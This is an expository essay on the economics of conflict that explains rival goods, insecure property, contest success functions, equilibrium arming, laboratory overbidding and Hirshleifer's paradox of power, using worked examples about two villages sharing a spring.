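# Rivalrous Goods, Control and the Economics of Conflict

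## Rival goods, insecure ownership and the meaning of conflict

The economics of conflict is the study of how people divide their effort between producing goods, taking goods from others and guarding their own. Most economists begin with owners who produce and trade, and assume that their property is secure. When property is insecure, a farmer spends part of the week building fences instead of growing crops, and a state buys tanks with money it could have spent on roads. Economists use much the same models for wars between states, civil wars, organised crime, lawsuits and lobbying. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival of the subject in the late 1980s, and most of the models date from then or later, but the questions go back at least to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and David Hume in the eighteenth.

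### Which goods are worth seizing

Whether anyone will try to seize a good depends largely on two of its properties. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, as with land, oil or a computer chip. It is excludable if its holder can keep others away from it without too much effort or expense. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, an article on the sources of economic growth, called rivalry purely technological but said that excludability depends on both technology and the law. The owner of a computer program, for instance, can shut others out by encrypting the code or by suing people who copy it. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods.

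| | Keeping others out is cheap | Keeping others out costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a car | Common-pool good: a parking space at a shopping centre |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: copy-protected software | Public good: basic research in physics |

Goods can move between categories. A shopper could in principle hire someone to guard a parking space, but the guard would cost more than the space is worth. If parking became valuable enough, the space would move one column to the left. Law can also move a good. McKean lists pasture among the common-pool goods, along with forests and fisheries, and Romer's *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990) gives the example of open-field pasture, which a legal system can make excludable by giving it owners.

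Rivalry gives a would-be taker a reason to push out the present user. If the good is non-rival, both can use it. But the taker must also be able to keep the good afterwards. If a fishing fleet drives its competitors off a stretch of ocean that nobody can patrol, more competitors will soon arrive.

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, reached a similar conclusion by sorting what people have into three kinds. Nobody can rob another person of an inner satisfaction. An attacker can ruin someone's health or strength, but gains no use of them. Only external possessions can pass from one person to another without loss, and there are too few of them to satisfy everybody. Romer's example of the ability to add fits this scheme. The skill is rival because the person who has it can be in only one place at a time. But it is attached to a body,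 so anyone who wants to seize it has to seize the person, as slavers did.

People contest goods that are only partly excludable. The present holder can keep them for a while, at some expense, but someone stronger can take them. If the holder could keep everyone out at no cost, an attack would be pointless, and there would also be no contest if exclusion were impossible.

People also fight over non-rival goods. Romer took three examples from newspapers. Two former employees of Du Pont had threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra, and had asked for $10 million. Intel was suing over secrets that a former employee had allegedly used. Investigators were looking into a firm that had made replacement turbine blades from General Electric's drawings, which were part of a design effort that General Electric valued at more than $200 million. The owners could still use their knowledge in all three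 cases, but Du Pont, for example, stood to lose the advantage of others not knowing how to make Lycra. That advantage is rival even though the recipe is not, because two firms cannot both be the only one that knows. So people can fight over a non-rival good when controlling it lets them shut others out. A non-rival good can also be an input to a rival one. For example, a chip design can serve any number of factories at once, but each finished chip can go to only one buyer.

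### Hume and Hobbes on scarcity and quarrel

Rivalry alone does not make people guard a thing. A lungful of air is rival, but nobody fences air, because there is plenty. Hume built an account of property on this observation in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, he argues, nobody would bother to call an object "mine", since a person who lost it could pick up another just as good. People would also have no use for property if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. At the other extreme, after a shipwreck or in a starving city under siege, people grab whatever will keep them alive, and Hume thinks no one would blame them.

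Hume thought people have property because their circumstances fall between extremes. Goods are scarce, but work and cooperation can increase them, and people are generous, but mostly to family and friends. The same reasoning covers cases where the rules of property fail. A decent person who falls among ruffians, far from any government, has no choice but to pick up a weapon, whoever owns it. Hume also required the parties to be roughly equal in power, a condition readers often overlook. If humans lived among rational creatures too weak to resist or to make humans feel the effects of their resentment, he argued, humans would owe those creatures gentle treatment but would have no reason to respect their property.

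Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), had started from rough equality too and drawn a grimmer conclusion. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or in alliance with others, so everyone has some hope of getting what they want. When two people want a thing they "cannot both enjoy", they become enemies. That phrase is close to the modern definition of a rival good. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel:

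- competition, in which people attack for gain;
- diffidence, an old word for distrust, in which they attack for safety;
- glory, in which they attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Distrust can lead someone who only wants to keep what they have to strike first, because waiting leaves the first move to a neighbour who may be thinking the same thing. Modern economic models deal mainly with gain and, to some extent, with safety, but they mostly leave out glory. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011), in *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, acknowledged that economists had contributed very little to the debate over how far feelings such as hatred and revenge drive wars. This gap matters because an account based on material gain may be wrong about a dispute in which the parties mainly want to humiliate each other.

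Hobbes and Hume disagreed about where property comes from. Hobbes held that there is no "mine and thine" until some common power can enforce it, and that until then a person owns a thing only for as long as they can keep it. Hume regarded the lawless state of nature as a philosophers' fiction. He thought people can settle who has what by convention, much as two people in a boat come to row together without any promise.

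### Anarchy, and what counts as conflict

Economists call Hobbes's condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above the parties can enforce ownership or agreements. Relations between states are the standard case. The parties may still make agreements, but as Skaperdas (2005) explains in *Anarchy*, they have to enforce these themselves, ultimately by threatening force. The word does not imply mayhem. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, described anarchy as a spontaneous order in which each contestant balances productive use of its resources against fighting to get or keep them. Hirshleifer also thought this order fragile, liable to collapse into a formless state or turn into a hierarchy.

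Ownership can be insecure to varying degrees inside a working state as well. Criminal groups control large parts of some economies where the police do not reach or where the law forbids the trade. In India, by one estimate from 2004, more than 90 percent of land titles were unclear. Hobbes gave a milder example, observing that even in countries with laws and armed officers to enforce them, people lock their doors at night and lock their chests against members of their own households.

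In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) define conflict as an interaction in which two or more parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. One army's tanks, for example, cancel part of what the opposing army's tanks can do. In ordinary production, inputs help each other, as when a second carpenter gets a roof finished sooner. Economists model conflict with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning or its share of the prize.

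An interaction can count as conflict in this sense without anyone getting hurt. Two companies that hire ever more expensive lawyers to argue over one patent are in conflict, and so are two lobbies that spend money to pull the same law in opposite directions. Football teams and colleagues competing for one promotion also qualify. Skaperdas and Vaidya therefore distinguish pure conflict, in which the parties' efforts bring no benefit to anyone else. Football is not pure conflict because spectators enjoy a hard-fought match, and neither is the race for promotion if the employer gets better work out of it. In 2011, Garfinkel and Skaperdas had made the absence of outside benefits part of the definition of conflict. The newer definition is wider, so calling something a conflict no longer implies that the effort is wasted.

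It is hard to judge whether lawsuits and lobbying are wasteful. Opposing lawyers help a court discover the truth, which has some value to everyone, but lobbyists can deliberately create ignorance, as the tobacco industry's did. Skaperdas and Vaidya say little about whether society gains or loses on balance from such non-violent contests. The case that spending on weapons is wasteful is stronger. One could object that the internet and other civilian technologies grew out of military research, but Skaperdas and Vaidya reply that a government that wants civilian technology could pay for it directly.

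### Scarcity, arming, threat and violence

Everyday talk of "conflict over resources" conflates scarcity, arming, threats and violence. Suppose two villages share a spring that cannot water all their fields. Water is scarce, but the villages can remain completely calm if a court has fixed each one's share and everyone expects the ruling to hold. If they do not expect that, each village may start paying for watchmen and rifles. This is arming, which means spending on the means to take or defend goods, whether or not fighting follows. Economists often write it as *g*, for guns. One village may then make a threat, telling the other to stop digging a new channel or see it wrecked, and violence begins when somebody wrecks the channel.

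Each of the four can occur without the next. Japan has spent more than $40 billion a year on its armed forces over the past decade, roughly 1 percent of its national income, without fighting anyone. Egypt once threatened to bomb water installations in Ethiopia if Ethiopia, which is upstream, went ahead with irrigation projects on the Nile. Such a threat can change another country's behaviour without being carried out.

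In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines war as a period in which everyone knows that the parties are willing to fight, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. He says kings are always in a "posture of war", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. But their subjects keep working behind those frontiers, so he thought the rivalry of kings less miserable than a war of individuals.

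Arms also serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent when they are not used, according to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), because what each side could expect to win in a fight affects what it can demand in negotiations. Battle deaths are therefore a poor measure of the losses from insecure ownership. A border can be quiet for decades while the countries on both sides spend heavily on arms to keep it that way, and the division of land may still reflect which side was better armed.

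### How economists assumed the problem away

Economists identified the problem early. Francis Edgeworth, a founder of mathematical economics, wrote in 1881 that self-interested people may act without or with the consent of those their actions affect, and that, broadly speaking, "the first species of action may be called war; the second, contract." In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto similarly distinguished effort to produce goods from effort to appropriate what others have produced. Later economists developed an elaborate theory of contract that left out war almost entirely.

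In *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, Skaperdas (2003) illustrates the omission with Robinson, who has fish, and Xena, a warrior princess who has coconuts. A textbook economist asks at what rate they will swap. But if Xena cares only about her own consumption, the usual theory can't explain from her motives why she doesn't take the fish by force. Economists exclude the possibility by assuming that somebody enforces property rights perfectly and at no cost, a condition Skaperdas and Vaidya call "Nirvana", a term they borrow from Harold Demsetz. Nobody then has any use for weapons, and all resources can go into things people want to consume. Trygve Haavelmo dropped the assumption in 1954, in what seems to have been the first economic model with a choice between producing and taking. Economists ignored the model, though Haavelmo later won a Nobel prize for work in statistics.

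Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the costs of conflict are too large for economists to assume away, and compare them with losses that economists teach their students to measure. Estimates of the efficiency loss from taxes run from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent of national income, and those from trade barriers from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. World military spending in 2023 was about 2.3 percent of world income, most of it in countries at peace on their own soil. That figure alone does not settle the matter, because it falls within the range for taxes and is a total outlay, whereas the tax figures are net losses after counting what the government receives. The argument is more persuasive when it includes the damage from wars themselves. Blomberg and Hess, whose estimates Skaperdas and Vaidya report, put the welfare cost of conflict at 8 percent of consumption on average across a large sample of countries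 over thirty years, and at close to half of consumption in many poor ones.

Arming is easy to explain when enforcement of ownership is not free and perfect. Two parties who want the same rival good, and cannot rely on anyone to settle who owns it, each have a reason to spend something on taking or guarding it, even if neither hates the other or has made a mistake. Violence is harder to explain because fighting usually destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. Both could do better by dividing the good roughly as a fight would have divided it and keeping what the fight would have destroyed. Skaperdas observes that parties under anarchy mostly accommodate one another and treat war as a last resort.

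The thesis to test is that rivalry and insecure ownership lead parties to arm, but that violence needs some further cause, such as one side's inability to make a credible promise not to use its future strength. The first claim is wrong, or at least too strong, if people often leave valuable, unprotected goods alone when no law or custom restrains them. The second would be doubtful if fighting broke out wherever the prize was valuable enough, even between parties who could see each other's strength and trust each other's promises.

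## How effort turns into control: contest functions

In the simplest contest, one side wins the whole of a prize of fixed size. Suppose the two villages that share a spring, A and B, now compete for all of it, and it is worth 100 to whichever wins. Neither gets back what it spends on arms. How much each spends depends on the contest function, because that determines how much an extra rifle raises a village's chance of winning.

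### The ratio form

Most economists use a formula that Gordon Tullock applied in 1980 to rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of making something. If A spends g_a on arms and B spends g_b, A's chance of winning is

p_a = g_a^m / (g_a^m + g_b^m)

When m is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket. If A spends 20 and B spends 10, A wins two times in three. The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in arming raises the chance of winning. With m at 2, A wins four times in five with the same spending. With m close to 0, the contest is nearly a coin toss, whatever either side spends. For a given m, only the ratio of spending matters, so 200 against 100 gives the same odds as 20 against 10.

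Decisiveness can also be seen as the absence of luck. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a model in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. For a suitable distribution of the random factor, this produces the ratio form, with a higher m meaning less randomness. They also report a derivation from research contests, in which companies pay for trials and the one with the best design gets the patent. If every trial is equally likely to produce the best design, a company that runs 20 of the 30 trials has a two-in-three chance of winning, just as in the lottery.

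Equal spending does not always give equal chances. Village A may sit on a hill above the spring. Economists allow for this with a bias parameter ψ, a number between 0 and 1:

p_a = ψ g_a^m / (ψ g_a^m + (1 − ψ) g_b^m)

Here ψ is A's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. If ψ is two thirds and m is 1, B has to spend twice as much as A to get an even chance. Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret ψ as better military technology or favourable geography, and in a lawsuit as the advantage of arguing for the truth. Chang, Sanders and Walia (2010), in *Conflict persistence and the role of third-party interventions*, cite the German invasion of France in 1940, when superior tactics overwhelmed Allied forces with roughly equal resources. The parameter is useful only if one can estimate it before the fight, because anyone can explain a victory afterwards by choosing a large enough ψ.

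### How much of the prize the contestants burn

Suppose n identical contestants compete for a prize V, with m equal to 1 and no bias, and each cares only about its average winnings minus its spending. One contestant spends g, and all the others together spend G. Its expected gain is

V × g / (g + G) − g

One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the expected winnings by V × G / (g + G)². The contestant therefore goes on spending until

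V × G / (g + G)² = 1

Since the contestants are identical, we can look for an outcome in which they all spend the same amount. Then G is (n − 1)g and the total is ng. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1) / (n²g) = 1, and so

g = (n − 1)V / n²

This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no contestant can gain by changing its spending while the others keep theirs the same. In equilibrium, each of the two villages spends 25. A village that faces an opponent spending 25 expects to gain 25 if it also spends 25, but only about 24.4 if it spends 20 and 24.5 if it spends 30. Together the villages spend 50, half the value of the spring, and have the same even chance they would have had if neither had bought a rifle.

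With ten contestants, each spends 9 and can expect a net gain of 1, while their combined spending is 90. As the number of contestants grows, the total approaches the full value of the prize. In some contests, part of this spending is not a loss to society. If companies compete for a licence by bribing an official, the official gains what they pay, but nobody gets such a benefit from the villages' rifles.

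### When a small lead is enough

The same derivation for two contestants, with m left in the formula, gives spending of mV/4 each. More decisive contests are more wasteful because a small lead is worth more. The table shows this for a prize of 100.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's spending | Each side's spending in equilibrium | Total burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 25 |
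| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 37.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 100 |
| No limit: the higher spender always wins | 100% | Random, between 0 and 100 | 100 on average |

The formula stops working when m is above 2. With m at 3, each village would have to spend 75 for an even chance at 100, and would do better to spend nothing. But if A dropped out, B would cut its own spending to almost nothing, and then A would want to compete again. No fixed pair of amounts is stable. With more contestants, the formula fails at lower values of m. The limit for n contestants is n/(n − 1), which is only about 1.1 for ten.

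In the limit, the higher spender always wins. If A spends 40, B can win by spending 41, and A would then want to spend 42. The villages can avoid this cycle by making their spending unpredictable. Suppose each picks a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A village that spends 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, and a village that spends 80 wins 80 percent of the time, so either amount breaks even on average. No amount does better, so neither village has a reason to change.

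Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game* (1994) that for every m above 2, there is an equilibrium in which contestants choose their spending at random, and that their combined spending never exceeds the prize on average. It can still exceed the prize in a particular contest. In *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* (1997), Baye, de Vries and Kovenock calculated how often this happens when the higher spender always wins. It happens exactly half the time with two contestants and about 44 percent of the time with a very large number.

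Economists usually avoid these complications by assuming that m is at most 1. Ewerhart objects that such limits have no proper economic motivation. His objection seems right insofar as m is meant to describe how fighting works, since nothing about weapons guarantees that a lead in them gives only a small advantage.

### Can both sides stay unarmed?

Under the ratio form, two contestants who want the same prize will always arm. If neither spends anything, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a single rifle would raise its owner's chance to 100 percent. Because this result is built into the formula, a model that uses the ratio form cannot serve as evidence that insecure ownership makes people arm.

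Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, regarded this as a crucial flaw, since countries do sometimes live in peace or surrender without resisting. He proposed that the chance of winning might depend on the difference between the two sides' arms:

p_a = 1 / (1 + exp(k(g_b − g_a)))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and k has a similar role to m. If k is 0.04, a side that spends 10 against 20 has a 40 percent chance, and one that spends 100 against 200 has a chance of about 2 percent. Under the ratio form with m at 1, both would have a chance of one in three. Under the exponential form, an unarmed side also keeps some chance, or some share, against an armed one. Hirshleifer thought this realistic because even an unopposed victor has to find and carry off the spoils, which takes resources.

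Peace without arms is now possible. When neither side has any arms, the first unit raises its owner's chance by k/4, so it is worth kV/4 and costs 1. Neither side wants to buy it as long as kV is no more than 4. With k at 0.04 and a spring worth 100, kV is exactly 4, so the two villages can just barely leave the spring unguarded. If the spring were worth 200, the first unit would be worth 2 and still cost 1, so the villages would not stay unarmed.

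One side may also give in. In Hirshleifer's example, k is again 0.04, and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and gets a 6.7 percent share. To match its rival, the second side would have to spend about 66 for an even chance at 100, which is worth only 50.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. He thought the difference form fitted better where the weaker side has refuges, or where the victor gets tired or distracted. The difference form also makes extra forces most valuable when the two sides are about equal, and he found some support for this in T. N. Dupuy's curves of combat between German and Allied troops in the Second World War. But in many models the difference form has no equilibrium in which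 each side chooses a fixed amount of effort, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas give as the reason economists use it less.

### Axioms and the trouble with data

Another way to defend a contest function is to list the properties that any reasonable one should have and prove that only one formula has them all. Skaperdas did this for both forms in *Contest success functions* (1996). Some of the properties are hard to dispute. For example, more effort should raise a contestant's chance of winning and lower the opponent's, and if two contestants swapped efforts, their chances should swap too.

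The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between any two parties to depend only on their own arms. Suppose A and B each have 50 rifles and C has 100. With m at 1, their chances are 25, 25 and 50 percent. If C withdraws, A and B have 50 percent each, so the odds between them are still even. The axiom would fail if C had been A's ally, or had been fighting mainly against B. Adding the requirement that doubling everyone's arms leaves their chances unchanged gives the ratio form. Requiring instead that chances stay the same when everyone gets the same extra amount of arms gives the difference form.

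The axioms therefore narrow the choice of contest function, but neither they nor the data have settled it. According to Jia and colleagues, some studies suggest that independence fails in many real contests. Researchers can rarely observe effort itself, so they use stand-ins such as troop numbers or casualties, which miss morale, intelligence and logistics. Contestants also adjust their effort as they learn how they are doing. When Jia tested contest functions on professional basketball, he excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. Even with good data, the main formulas fit almost equally well, so in most applications researchers assume a value for m without measuring it.

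### People spend more than the theory predicts

In a laboratory, researchers can set the contest function and see what each person spends. Millner and Pratt ran the first such test of Tullock's model in 1989. Pairs of people competed for $8, and the model predicted that each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 such studies and finds significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess over the equilibrium prediction was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In some experiments the average participant lost money.

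Overspending increases with the number of contestants. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta reports, players spent more than the Nash equilibrium predicts by 30 percent in groups of two, 61 percent in groups of four and 230 percent in groups of nine. The nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize.

Confusion explains part of this. A person who does not understand the game may pick any amount they can afford, so people with more money to spend should overspend more. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where each person would spend 22.5 in equilibrium. Those who received 60 to spend spent 29.3 on average, and those who received 40 spent 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 that random choice would give. But the larger sum also made people richer, which may have made them more willing to spend. Mistakes also reduce payoffs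 only slightly. In the example of the villages, spending 30 instead of 25 lowers the average payoff by less than half a unit.

Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it, and they tended to spend more on real prizes too. A few may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid, or may have been confused. Others want to finish ahead of their rivals, even if it leaves them worse off. People may also overrate small chances, which would help explain the results for large groups, but the same theory predicts too little spending with two contestants. Aversion to risk or loss cannot explain the excess spending, since both usually make people spend less.

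How much contestants overspend depends on the rules. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that people do not necessarily overspend in two-player contests where the higher spender always wins. Spending is also closer to the prediction when contestants divide the prize in proportion to their efforts instead of drawing lots for it. In theory, dividing the prize and drawing lots are equivalent for anyone who cares only about average gains.

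Experience reduces overspending but does not reliably end it. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reanalysed the same 30 studies and found that people overspent more in one-off contests than in repeated ones, though the studies came from only five Western countries. In the experiment in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), contestants faced the same opponents for 20 rounds and persistently overspent.

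These percentages may not apply to governments or companies. Participants usually play with money the experimenter has given them, and they spend less when they have had to earn it. When two contestants can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. Outside the laboratory, lobbyists often spend very little compared with what they stand to win, which puzzled Tullock. Still, the experiments show that waste can exceed the equilibrium level.

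### What the formulas leave out

A contest function gives the parties' odds if they fight, but not whether they will fight or settle. In the basic model, they choose their arms once, at the same time, and the contest then ends. Real rivals watch each other, rearm after a defeat and think about the next war. Chang and colleagues point out that contests repeated over many periods are hard or impossible to solve mathematically, so modellers often assume that the parties look only one period ahead.

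In the basic model, the winner also receives the prize undamaged, and the prize stays at V however much effort the contestants put in. In practice, a battle over a spring may foul the water, and a village that puts half its people on guard duty will have a smaller harvest.

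## Producing or taking: what happens when nothing is secure

When the contestants produce the prize themselves, every hour they spend on arms makes it smaller. Haavelmo included the choice between producing and taking in his 1954 model because he thought it important for understanding economic development. Hirshleifer published an early version of today's standard model in 1988. Skaperdas gave a more general treatment in 1992, in which the parties' contributions can complement each other. In 1995, Grossman and Kim separated the means of attack from the means of defence.

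### Two villages and one harvest

Suppose villages A and B each have 100 units of resources, a mixture of labour and land. Each unit can become one unit of arms or one unit of grain. All the grain goes into a pool, and a ratio-form contest decides who gets it. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, nobody can take the labour or the land, only the grain.

The pool need not be a real granary. If the villages care only about average gains, one can also read A's chance of winning as the share of its own grain that it manages to keep and the share of B's grain that it carries off. Either way, A's expected income is

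g_a^m / (g_a^m + g_b^m) × (200 − g_a − g_b)

More arms raise the first factor and shrink the second. When both villages spend the same amount g, one more unit of arms raises A's chance by m/(4g), and the pool holds 2(100 − g). The extra unit also costs a unit of grain, but A had only an even chance of getting that grain anyway. A therefore arms until

m/(4g) × 2(100 − g) = 1/2

The solution is g = 100m/(1 + m), or mR/(1 + m) for any level of resources R. When m is 1, each village puts 50 into arms, so half of all resources are wasted and each village can expect 50 units of grain. If neither had armed, each could have had 100. The villages waste a third of their resources when m is 0.5 and two thirds when m is 2.

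With a fixed prize, the formula stopped working when m was above 2, because a village did better by dropping out and keeping its money. Here a village that disarms only adds grain to a pool that its armed neighbour will take. Even with m at 9, when each village puts 90 of its 100 units into arms, neither would gain by disarming.

These losses are far larger than the 2.3 percent of world income that goes to armed forces. One reason is that law protects most income in most countries, while the villages have no law at all. Older societies may have come closer to the model. Skaperdas and Vaidya observe that until about two centuries ago, much of the large-scale capital consisted of walls, castles and siege machines, and no civilian organisation matched the logistics of the more sophisticated armies. This suggests that the best engineering went into warfare, though it doesn't show what fraction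 of all labour did.

### Walls and swords

In the village model, the same rifle can guard one's own grain and take the neighbour's. A wall, by contrast, can only guard grain. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Grossman and Kim modelled this difference with the biased contest function, in which equal spending gives unequal chances of winning.

For example, suppose A has a crop worth 100 and builds a wall before B decides whether to attack. Let m be 1 and ψ be 0.8, so that a unit spent on the wall offsets four units spent on swords. If A spends h on the wall, B's first unit of swords brings in 100/(4h). Once h reaches 25, that is no more than the unit costs, so B doesn't attack and A has 75 left after paying for the wall. If a unit of wall offset only one unit of swords, A would still do best to spend 25, but B would then spend 25 on swords and take half the crop, leaving A with 25.

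So one side may arm while the other does not, and nobody takes anything. This depends on B seeing the wall before deciding whether to attack. If B had to decide without seeing it, A would be tempted not to build it whenever it expected no attack, and B would then have a reason to attack.

### Why the better producer gets less

Return to the common pool, with m at 1 and 100 units of resources each, but suppose that A's good is now worth 2 a unit and B's is still worth 1. The value of the pool is

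Y = 2(100 − g_a) + (100 − g_b)

A unit of arms now costs the pool 2 if A buys it and 1 if B buys it. Each village arms until the gain from a better chance equals its own expected part of that cost:

For A: Y × g_b / (g_a + g_b)² = 2 × g_a / (g_a + g_b)

For B: Y × g_a / (g_a + g_b)² = g_b / (g_a + g_b)

Dividing the first line by the second gives (g_b / g_a)² = 2, so B buys about 1.41 times as many arms as A. A spends about 44, B spends about 62, and the pool is worth 150. B takes about 59 percent of the pool, or 88, although it contributed only 38. A contributed 112 and gets the remaining 62. If ownership had been secure, A would have had 200 and B 100.

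The productive village gives up more output when it arms, so it arms less, even if B is no greedier. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe this in terms of trade theory, with the less productive side having a comparative advantage in grabbing. In an ordinary competitive market, a person whose good is more valuable earns more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that conflict reverses this for a broad class of contest functions that treat both sides alike, and for more general kinds of production.

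This result depends on A being better only at making useful things. In the example, a unit of resources yields one unit of arms in either village, but a country that is good at making tractors is often good at making tanks. If A were twice as productive at both, it would be as if A had 200 units of resources, and each village would produce 75 units' worth of arms. They would then split a pool of 150 evenly. A would no longer do worse than B, but it would get only the same amount despite being twice as productive.

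Skaperdas and Vaidya cite historical support, noting that knights, lords and other specialists in violence generally consumed more than the peasants who grew the food. They call the inverse relation a tendency and accept that some well-paid people are also more productive. The history fits the model but hardly tests it, because knights would have lived well off peasants whatever had led them to take up arms. The model's distinctive claim is that people arm because they have less to lose by not producing. Similar incentives may exist inside firms, where an employee whose ordinary work is worth little gives up little by spending time currying favour with the boss. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite work by Milgrom and by Rajan and Zingales that finds the same tendency in organisations that do not restrain such behaviour.

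### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position because it is rational for them to fight harder, although one might expect the rich to use their wealth to arm and grow richer still.

Suppose A has 140 units of resources and B has 60, both are equally productive, and m is 1. The gain from another rifle depends on the size of the pool, and making it means producing one less unit of grain, so both villages face the same calculation and each puts 50 units into rifles. That is just over a third of A's resources and five sixths of B's. A adds 90 units of grain to the pool and B adds 10, and each can expect to get 50. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

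| Case (m = 1) | Arms: A, B | Value of the pool | Expected income: A, B | Income if ownership were secure: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal villages | 50, 50 | 100 | 50, 50 | 100, 100 |
| A's good worth twice as much | 44, 62 | 150 | 62, 88 | 200, 100 |
| A has 140 units, B has 60 | 50, 50 | 100 | 50, 50 | 140, 60 |

Complete equality, which Hirshleifer called the strong form of the paradox, requires the poorer side to have enough resources to match the richer side's arms. If A has 160 units and B has 40, B puts all 40 into arms and A puts in about 49. B then gets about 45 percent of the pool, although it began with only a fifth of the resources. This is the weak form, in which the gap narrows but does not close.

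The paradox can also fail. Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its share when conflict is decisive enough. If m is 5 for the villages with 140 and 60, B spends all 60 on arms and A spends about 76. That modest lead wins A about 76 percent of the pool, more than the 70 percent of resources it started with.

The equal split holds if the villages do not mind risk and one side's output is a perfect substitute for the other's. If either assumption fails, Garfinkel and Skaperdas note, the side with more resources also has the better chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought the paradox helped explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. He may have been right, but in a democracy a simpler explanation is that the poor have more votes.

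### Turning down a better tool

The first two rows of the table also show what happens if A invents something that doubles the value of its output. The pool grows by 50, but A's income rises by only 12 and B's by 38. A will not pay more than 12 for the invention, even though it is worth 50 to the two villages together.

Skaperdas and Vaidya report that Francisco Gonzalez showed in 2005 that people may reject a superior technology that costs them nothing, because becoming more productive would put them at a disadvantage in the contest. In the village model, the strategic loss cancels most of A's gain from the invention, but A is still 12 better off with it than without it. An outright refusal must therefore depend on something that this simple model lacks.

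The water mill is the historical illustration. People in the Roman world had it by the first century AD, but it did not come into general use until the eleventh. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention that many other inventions from the classical world and China had a similar history. Insecure ownership is one possible reason. Another is that a landowner with plenty of cheap labour has little use for a mill, and we cannot tell from the long delay alone which reason mattered more.

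Even a moderate reluctance to invest can lead to large losses over time. In models of economic growth with appropriation, resources that go into arms this year are missing from next year's capital stock, and the losses compound.

### When anarchy breaks down

So far, the villages have taken grain from each other but not land. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer let the contestants fight over the resource base and asked when anarchy could last. His examples of anarchy include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He concluded that anarchy lasts only if conflict is not too decisive and everyone's income is enough to survive on.

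Suppose A and B hold 55 and 45 percent of the land, and both always spend the same fraction of their land's yield on arms. In each round they divide the land again according to the contest function, and the outcome depends on its decisiveness, m. If m is 0.5, A's share falls to 52.5 percent after one round and 51.3 after two, moving towards equality. If m is 1, the shares stay at 55 and 45. If m is 2, A's share rises to 60 percent, then 69, then 83, and reaches 96 after four rounds. The side with more land can spend more on arms and so win still more land, and B soon has almost nothing left to fight with. This is a simplification, because the contestants in Hirshleifer's model choose how much to spend, but it shows why a value of m that only causes waste when land is secure can eliminate one side when land is insecure.

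The minimum income matters because arming uses up resources that villages need to live. In the model with equal villages, each can expect an income of R/(1 + m), which is 50 with 100 units of resources and m at 1. If a village needs 60 to feed itself, the arrangement cannot last, although both would have plenty if neither armed. With m at 0.5, each would have about 67 and could carry on.

If anarchy collapses into a formless state, which Hirshleifer called amorphy, nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live like this. Their food moves about too much to be worth defending, so they eat what they find and move on.

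Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, objected that Hirshleifer had treated each contestant as a single actor. In a real group, each member bears the full cost of their own fighting but shares the gains with the rest of the group, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Accounting for this reversed Hirshleifer's result, and groups could keep both fighting and producing even with m above 1 and strict income requirements. The balance gradually becomes easier to upset as fighting becomes more decisive or more costly, and it is also more fragile when the groups are of equal size or differ in how efficiently they fight.

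The disagreement is partly about who the contestants are. Hirshleifer's limit seems more relevant to a well-drilled army or a dictatorship that can make people fight, and Hausken's result to loosely organised bands whose members can slip away. If so, a group that stops its members from shirking may make the whole system less stable.

### Power that can be stored

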